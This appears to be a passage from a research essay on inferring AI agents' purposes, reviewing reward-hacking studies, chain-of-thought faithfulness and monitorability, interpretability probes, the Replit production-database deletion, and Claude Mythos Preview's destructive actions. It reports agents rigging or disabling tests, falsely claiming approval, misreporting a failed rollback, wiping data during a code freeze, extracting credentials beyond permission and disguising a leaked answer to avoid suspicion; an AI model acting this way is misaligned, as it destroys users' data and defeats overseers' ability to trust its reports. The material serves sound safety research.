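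When one expected test result was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve real software projects with many files. It passed 54% when the researchers kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. On simpler, single-file problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected result.

A high score on this benchmark doesn't always mean that the agent did harm. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed an altered test back and left a comment explaining why the altered version could not be right. It was correct, but it broke the rule against editing tests. An agent that deleted obsolete tests despite a ban would get the same score as one that deleted good tests to pass.

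Some of GPT-5's methods are harder to excuse. One task required a value to equal two different pieces of text at once. GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counted as equal to any text, and put it in the software itself. This made the software worse and had no obvious use except to pass the tests.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions in the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. Every version prohibited modifying the tests. Under the loosest version, which also asked for all tests to pass, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time. When the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass, the rate fell to 1%. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

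In another version, the agent could end the run by flagging the task for a human. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent whose only end was a passing result would not have flagged the task, because that meant giving up on a pass. Passing was therefore probably not GPT-5's only end. Its end may have been to finish the task in an acceptable way, and without the option it had to keep submitting code.

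The researchers also made the tests read-only, which resembles locking the backups in the migration example. An agent that edits tests as a means to passing should then look for another method. The change was especially effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, even though other methods such as rigging comparisons were still possible. Opus 4.1 may have been less willing to damage the software for a pass, or it may have edited the tests because it thought they were wrong, in which case it would have had no reason to rig the software instead.

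### Weighing the cost of honesty

If a model cheats as a means to a result that it could also get honestly, making the honest route easier should reduce cheating. *Model Incrimination*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

Some of the same researchers had tested this with a game of noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board against a very strong computer opponent. A win scored 10 points, and a loss or draw scored −1. The models could tamper with the game or buy a hint that gave the best next move. The researchers varied the price of a hint and ran the game 20 times at each price.

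As hints became more expensive, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro bought fewer and cheated more. At a price of 11 points, a win with one hint was worth 10 − 11 = −1, the same as a loss, and these models almost never bought one. The weaker models o3-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B still often bought hints at that price.

This is good evidence that the stronger models cheated as a means to points. But they weren't only maximizing points, because cheating lost them none, and a model maximizing only points would have cheated even when a hint lost it very few. The result for the weaker models is less informative. Buying a useless hint shows that a model hasn't worked out what the hint is worth, or doesn't act on it, but it doesn't show that the model's cheating had no purpose.

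*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that prompts did little to stop it. Most of the cheating disappeared when the model had to play against a human. It may have given weight to its human opponent, or it may have treated the puzzle as a challenge in which any method was allowed.

The evidence is mixed on whether models cheat more when tasks are harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that most cheated more as tasks got harder, as expected if cheating replaces honest work. Zhong and colleagues found that their models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. However, their altered tasks had no honest solution at any level of difficulty, and an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat.

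### Reward hacking in 2026

Newer models still reward hack, at rates that depend heavily on the task. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, one of METR's tests. The software company Cursor reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out.

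Instructions against hacking have reduced it more in Claude models than they did in o3 in METR's experiment, but have not eliminated it. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems without such an instruction and 20% with one. Opus 4.6 hacked 45% without the instruction and 37.5% with it.

When a user is present, an agent can also try to influence what the user believes. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions in 2026. It found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

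A false claim of approval does not make a test pass. It can help an agent only by changing what someone believes, so such cases fit the approval-seeking hypothesis better than the disabled tests do. The claim could still be a mistake or come from a habit of writing confident reports. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could tell the agent that the user will ignore its report and rely only on an independent check.

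OpenAI and Apollo Research compared the influence of users and graders more directly. According to Rogero, they trained o3 on different assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then observed its behaviour when these conflicted. It strongly favoured what the grader would reward, increasingly so as training progressed. For o3, at least, a user's false belief may often have been a side effect of satisfying a grader.

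### When the developer permits the hack

Learning to reward hack can change how a model behaves on other tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

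A more successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can still delete tests and earn the same reward, but it is following instructions when it does. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that researchers do not have a good understanding of why it works.

Deleting tests is a means to a passing result whether or not the developer permits it. Permission changes only whether the model is going against the developer's wishes. If permission affects how the model later behaves on other tasks, training must be reinforcing more than a habit of deleting tests. It may also be teaching the model to disregard the developer's wishes when doing so increases its reward. An investigator would therefore need the training prompts as well as the record of rewards.

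Forbidding a hack during training does not reliably prevent a model from learning it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on coding tasks with loopholes, using prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking, but all four models still learned to do it. If the loophole stays open, a developer who bans deleting tests may still reward the model for deleting them.

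## Reasons that agents give for harmful actions

An agent often gives a written reason for deleting something. In the backup example, it might write in its chain of thought, "The backups take up most of the disk, so I'll delete them to make room," and then run the command. Or it might run the command without comment and give the same reason an hour later, when the operator asks what happened. The reason may have helped cause the deletion if the agent wrote it beforehand, because a language model's earlier text is part of the input for what it generates next. If the agent wrote it afterwards, it is a self-explanation and can at most be evidence of what caused the deletion.

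Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not act for that reason. Suppose the agent has the information that the backups fill the disk, but deletes the folder by reflex because its name contains "old". The agent could accurately state a good reason for the deletion, even though that reason played no part in it.

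Davidson held that a person acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action, and he later added that it must do so in the right way. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, and the man falls. His wish causes the fall, but he doesn't let go in order to be rid of the weight.

People also misreport their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read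 about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

An investigator can compare an AI agent's explanation of a harmful action with the explanation an outsider would give from the log alone. If the two are the same, the agent's explanation adds little to the log.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A common test resembles the stocking experiment. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a different option. If it switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

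Turpin and colleagues did an early version of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option on new questions and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended their test to 12 models with downloadable weights. The table gives some of the rates at which models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer:

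| Model | Chen and colleagues | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | not tested | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | not tested | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | not tested | 39.7% |

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 depend heavily on the method. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Redwood Research reran the test in 2026 and couldn't reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for R1 either. When two models judged the same R1 transcripts, the older one detected far less acknowledgement than the newer one. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

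Redwood Research's rerun covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed some wrong hints and acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed. However, the developers of many recent models release only summaries of the reasoning, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for older models.

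The text an investigator reads also matters. Using a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but there is also little need to explain the reasoning behind an answer to a multiple-choice question. In either case, an operator who sees only an agent's closing message could miss a reason given openly in its reasoning.

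The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It notes that any ordinary-language account of a network's computation has to be selective. An agent that writes "The disk is full, so I'll delete the largest folder" may be giving its real purpose but omitting that the folder holds the backups. Reasoning can also include too much. When Kimi K2.5 explained why it was warning investors, it cited several motives that turned out to have little effect.

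### Changing the written reasoning

Reasoning can also be tested by altering it and checking whether the outcome changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The error led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. On the easy problems, the model nearly always ignored the error, so the written steps had little effect on the answer.

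*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that move files. Each task came as a pair of versions, one with a certain file locked and one with it unlocked. Using its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When it was given the locked version with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the version changed the outcome in at most two pairs.

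This is strong evidence that the reasoning helped cause the action. But when the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in its reasoning rather than the facts that were supposed to justify it. A sentence like "I'll delete the backups to make room" also contains a plan and a justification. The words "I'll delete the backups" might lead to the command while "to make room" has no effect, in which case Davidson's distinction would apply within a single sentence.

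In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents given reasoning from a different decision assigned a probability of about 60–67% to the action that went with that reasoning and only 13–17% to their original action. Edits to the reasoning had less effect when the agent already strongly preferred an action.

A model may even choose an action before it writes the reasoning that precedes that action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a network's activity, before it had produced any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. When altering that activity changed the decision, the reasoning often rationalised the new decision.

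Experiments that remove a model's reasoning can overstate how much its content affects decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that cutting the reasoning short changed many of a model's decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format, not from losing the content. The content did have a modest effect, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones.

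### When a task is too hard to do without writing

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring argue that these failures matter less for dangerous behaviour, because such behaviour usually requires a lot of reasoning. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a longer series of steps has to pass through the text the model writes. The paper adds that this text could still look harmless while the incriminating part of the reasoning stays hidden.

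METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested this argument in August 2025 with mathematics problems that the models could not solve and clues that gave away the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the models could not use them without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found at most three in which a model both hid its working and failed to mention the clue. METR counted a run as faithful if the reasoning showed the main steps, even if the model never acknowledged using a clue. The prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

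Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. When a hint required calculation, they chose the hinted option hardly more often than they would have without the hint, and when they did follow the hint, they showed the calculation. Models differ, though, in which calculations they can do without writing them out. Most of the 11 had to write out their work to multiply numbers of several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

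The argument is not very reassuring about the backup example, because a capable model can probably take the one easy step from "the disk is full" to "delete the largest folder" without writing it down. An agent that has to locate the backups, get permission to delete them and conceal the loss is more likely to write down its purpose.

Even on hard tasks, the written reasoning can omit something important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave the model Qwen3-8B patients' records and asked it to diagnose thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. They then removed one fact from the record and compared how often the model was right:

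R = (success with the fact − success without it) / success with the fact

For example, if the model is right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, R is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2, so the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In the experiment, this share averaged at least 19% for sex and 24% for another entry in the record, but the model almost never cited either as a factor in its reasoning.

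Bürger and colleagues also tried adding the fact only after the model had settled on a diagnosis. Adding the patient's sex at that point had about 7% of the full effect, which suggests that most of its influence worked through the reasoning without appearing in it. It could do this by slightly biasing many steps. The experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest agents. But the mechanism is a concern for claims about purpose, because an agent that gives slightly too much weight to finishing the migration at every step could end up deleting the backups without ever writing that finishing mattered more than the data.

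*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that correct answers often come with invalid written steps, and that this happens more often on harder problems.

### Explanations after the action

A model's account of its own processing can be wrong even when it has no reason to mislead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, another worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools (add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens), an explanation that anyone could have given from the question and answer alone.

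Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their own earlier states. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which Lindsey placed an unrelated word in Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of that word in the network's earlier activity, Claude more often accepted the word as intended. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer depended on more than the text.

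An agent's explanation of its own action may be evidence of what it was aiming at, but it isn't reliable. In one test, a planted concept led Claude to claim an intention it had not formed. In a related test, even the best model noticed and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

Models can also describe their general tendencies after training that never mentioned those tendencies. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful on unrelated questions. They then tried to reverse this by training the models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79 with their measured harmfulness.

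The trivia models' self-ratings matched their actual harmfulness less closely after the second round of training. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, but their self-ratings fell further, from 0.62 to 0.14. The self-ratings might come from the character the training produced rather than from the models inspecting their own behaviour.

These ratings don't explain particular actions. In one question, Vaugrante and colleagues asked what the model would prefer when harm was a possible side effect. The harmful option was "Accepting or increasing harm if it serves your goals". A model could choose this option whether it tolerates harm as a side effect or uses harm as a means.

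### The Replit agent that "panicked"

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a command that wiped the app's live database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

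The agent's account changed during the conversation. Hackaday (2025) quotes an early message in which the agent said that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it. Lemkin then asked whether the agent had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze. The agent said it had, listed the instructions it had violated and later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". According to Fortune (2025), it said it had panicked in response to empty queries (database requests that return nothing).

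Much of this confession repeated information from the log or from Lemkin's question. The agent's instructions included the freeze, and the log would show the command and any empty queries before it. The agent also claimed that the empty queries made it panic, and that this led to the deletion. The log can show that the queries came before the deletion, but not that they caused it.

Even if the agent had panicked, panic would be a cause of its action rather than a purpose, so "I panicked" doesn't answer Anscombe's question "Why?" The statement is equally consistent with three explanations of why the agent ran the command. It may have been trying to repair tables that seemed broken, which would make the loss of the records a side effect. It may have wanted to clear out records that it took to be faulty, in which case the loss was a means. Or it may have treated the database as already empty,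 and so foreseen no loss.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. That claim was easier to check. Lemkin recovered the data, and The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged even the agent's statement that it had deleted the database, but Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

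Lemkin's questions probably shaped the agent's answers. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that Lemkin had the agent write a grovelling apology letter, and argues that forcing a model to admit mistakes is a really bad idea. People often blame panic when they apologize, and a model trained on such text could give the same excuse regardless of what caused the deletion.

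An investigator could give the log to a model that was not involved in the incident and ask it the same questions as if it had run the command. If that model also gave panic as the reason, the original confession would be no better than an outsider's guess. To test the claim itself, the investigator could restore the app to its state just before the command and run the agent many times, with queries that return records in some runs and nothing in others. To find the agent's purpose, the investigator could add a command that repairs the tables without erasing anything. An agent that needed only working tables could use that command, but one whose goal was to remove the records would still have a reason to erase them.

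Replit began separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data whatever the agent's motive. Similar incidents continued elsewhere. Jack Vanlightly recounts that a few days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to a user who was trying it out. The PocketOS deletion followed in April 2026.

### What a stated purpose establishes

Suppose the migration agent wrote "I'll delete the backups in order to free space" in its log before running the command. This would be good evidence of foresight, which matters for oblique intent, because it shows that the model had connected the deletion with freeing space and makes it hard to argue that the agent had overlooked the backups. If the agent wrote the same sentence afterwards, it would show only that the model could make the connection once it had the results. Investigators can also misinterpret what a model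 wrote at the time, as Anthropic did with one model's stated belief in a security incident.

To show that the loss was a means, an investigator also needs evidence that the agent deleted the backups because doing so would free space. One way to get this evidence is to move the backups to another disk, where deleting them would not free the space the agent needs. If the agent then stops deleting them, its behaviour fits its stated purpose. If it writes that the move has removed any reason to delete them but deletes them anyway, the stated purpose did not produce the command.

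## Evidence from inside the network

If an agent's written reason did not produce its command, something else in the network did. Researchers can record a network's activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. They can also change those numbers and watch what the network does next. In the backup example, three findings together would justify calling the loss of the backups a means:

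1. Before running the command, the network represents the loss of the backups.
2. It represents this loss as freeing the space that the migration needs.
3. It acts differently when someone alters that link, for example by changing the activity that represents the backups as filling the disk.

A foreseen side effect meets only the first condition. If the agent in case B noticed that its command would reach the second disk, its network would represent the coming loss, but as one that frees no useful space. A reflex could meet only the first two conditions, if the network contained the relevant knowledge but the command did not depend on it. The third condition therefore separates having a reason from acting for it, a distinction Davidson drew.

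| | Represents the loss | Represents the loss as freeing the needed space | Acts differently when that link changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseen side effect | Yes | No | No |
| Reflex | Possibly | Possibly | No |

Internal evidence could also help with the closeness problem. If the network's activity before the command represents a large folder but not backups, the agent's model of its action probably did not include the loss of the company's data.

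### Reading activity and changing it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activity. To build one for the first condition, a researcher could run the agent many times, record the activity just before each command, and label each recording by whether the backups were then lost. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* a score:

score of k = w_k · g

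Here g is the list of activity values and w_k is the list of weights the probe has learned for answer k. The probe picks the answer with the highest score.

An accurate probe shows that the information is available in the activity, but not that the network uses it. A complicated probe might itself compute, from a stored list of files, that the backups will disappear. A probe might also track something that usually accompanies the loss, such as a coming deletion of any kind. Researchers can guard against the first problem by using small probes and comparing them with probes given only the network's input. The second requires test cases where the loss and what usually accompanies it do not occur together, such as deletions that spare the backups.

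To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene on the activity. One simple method adds the probe's weights for a chosen answer:

g′ = g + w_k

If the network uses the information in the form the probe reads, it should now act as if that answer were true. But any large disturbance can change behaviour, so researchers compare the result with the effect of random changes of similar size.

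### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learned to play Sokoban from reward, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It solves more levels when it can compute for longer before acting. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 4.7% when the network receives the opening position ten times. This suggests planning, but a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might also benefit from more computation.

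In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe used only the network's activity at that square and had 160 adjustable numbers, yet the probes did far better than ones given the board itself.

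Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first planned a direct route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans matched its later moves better and better, which is consistent with the agent using the time to improve its plan.

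They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never" weights at squares on the short route and the weights for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Layer | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
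|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes diverted the agent too, but the difference in effect is large, especially in the last layer. This is good evidence that the decoded plans help determine what the agent does.

### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They identified 59 as path channels, which store future moves. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high number at a square means a box there will go right.

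The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets. Small patterns of weights then extend each path square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these numbers back along the path and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes remain, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

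When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

Their results also show how a probe can mislead. Changing the agent-movement channels directly produced the intended move in 53.2% of cases, compared with only 20.7% for interventions based on an earlier probe for the agent's movement. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that such probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, as well as to those that carried it. For boxes, the gap was much smaller, at 86.3% against 82.5%.

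A planned push in Sokoban comes close to meeting all three conditions for being a means. The network represents the push before making it, as part of a path that leads to a target. Its weights encode where each push will move the box, and if an obstacle breaks the path, the network can drop the earlier pushes in its plan as well. The policy therefore has an explicit plan in the interpretability researcher's sense, although nobody wrote the plan or the procedure that makes it, and the plan doesn't appear in a log of the policy's moves.

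The network prefers short routes, which scored higher in training because the agent lost 0.1 points for each move. But the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter path because its two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The penalty helps explain why training produced this mechanism, but the agent does not seem to choose a route by comparing lengths.

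None of these pushes harms anything. A designer could add a plant that is crushed when a box is pushed onto its square. If the plant stood on the best route, the network could plan that route without representing the crushing. If the plant blocked the way until a box crushed it, an investigator could look for activity linking the crushed plant to the open path. That search would be easier than in most networks, because DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

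### Rhymes, maps and goals in language models

Language models have no such layout, but some of their activity also represents words they have yet to write. In the 2025 study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity already represented candidates for that line's last word, such as "rabbit". It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

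Arghal and colleagues looked for more complicated plans in their grid-world study. They tested whether GPT-OSS-20B collected useless keys and trained probes to reconstruct its map of the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 75.7%, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that information is missing. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

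These maps helped explain some of the model's errors. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded grid. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that they were not directed at the goal, when the model was often moving sensibly toward a location slightly away from it.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the next ten moves at once. Before the model wrote its reasoning, their best probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, which is low but well above the roughly 0.1% (0.25⁵) expected from guessing. After the reasoning, the probe predicted the next move better but long sequences worse.

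The interventions were much less successful than in Sokoban. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the model's choice of move. To change it, the researchers had to replace activity in all the layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. They describe the causal link between the decoded information and behaviour as an open problem.

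Probing for a goal is also difficult because the prompt contains the goal's location, so a network could represent it accurately without trying to get there. A probe for "the agent wants to reach this square" would need training examples in which the agent knows about a square but pursues something else. Similarly, a probe for the second condition in the backup example would need cases in which the agent knows that the backups are large but deletes them for another reason. Researchers would first have to establish the agent's reason in each case, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal. They can partly avoid this problem by training models to pursue known goals, but those models may represent their goals differently from the model under investigation.

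The same issue affects monitors for bad behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect the signal. Such a probe could alert a developer when a coding agent deletes failing tests, but it would not show whether the agent wanted a passing result or the developer's approval, because the signal could accompany either motive.

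### Putting activity into words

A probe can answer only the question its designers thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended method. They make two copies of a language model. One, the verbaliser, turns a piece of the original model's activity into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered activity h′ close to the original h:

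error = average of |h − h′|²

share explained = 1 − error / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A share of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep them readable mainly by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text.

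The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean history, a verbaliser named a source that wasn't in the text. Claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text, but there is no comparable record of a model's goals. A description such as "wants to free space" is therefore a hypothesis to test with other methods.

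The reconstructor makes one such test possible. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of the line about the carrot, the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then converted both descriptions back into activity and added the difference to the model's activity. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the intervention worked only about half the time. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might simply have made the model more likely to write that word.

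A second experiment avoided that problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and changed the network's activity to match at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did after a random change, even though the edit did not include any number to write.

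This comes close to testing the third condition, because the researchers changed what the model represented as the result of an even answer. It does not settle whether the model was seeking reward, because the model may have treated the formula as a sign of what its developers wanted, and the edit would have changed that too. A penalty also gives the model a new reason to avoid even numbers. A better edit would make the model represent odd and even answers as earning the same reward, which would remove the original reason without adding another.

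The timing of a description matters as much as its content. In another case, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the reported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the network's computation supported this by showing that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

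### Destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic applied several of these methods to real cases in which earlier versions of the model, working as a coding agent, had done something destructive without permission. For example, the model had deleted files the user had not asked it to delete and changed a live database when asked for a diagnosis. Anthropic believes the final version does such things much less often.

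The researchers used features, which are patterns of activity that another network has learned to pick out. Researchers label each feature by the text that activates it. Features for unsafe or rule-breaking actions were often active while the model took destructive steps, and the verbaliser's descriptions were consistent with this. Anthropic similarly describes the later Claude Mythos 5 as aware that such actions are transgressive while it takes them. These findings support something close to the first condition, although a model can represent an action as risky without representing the particular harm that follows.

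To find out what influenced these actions, the researchers cut each record just before the damage, changed the model's internal activity and had it continue from that point many times. Strengthening patterns for calm emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and destroy more. Strengthening patterns for frustration or paranoia, or for traits such as caution, made it deliberate more and destroy less. Like the Replit agent's supposed panic, these emotions and traits are causes of destructive behaviour rather than purposes the behaviour serves.

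The purpose is clearer in a case where a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. After the user objected that it had done this before, the model searched the file system for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks were active, along with features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk.

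The fallback features fit that natural reading, but they would also be active in a model that had learned to keep trying commands after an error, whether or not the credentials could help. Anthropic did not report altering the link between the credentials and the signature. An experimenter could do that by making the model represent the change as no longer needing a signature, then checking whether the search stopped.

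A case of concealment gives better evidence for the first two conditions. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it. It also widened the margin of error around its answer, reasoning that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once it had the answer, and features for avoiding suspicion became active as it chose the margin.

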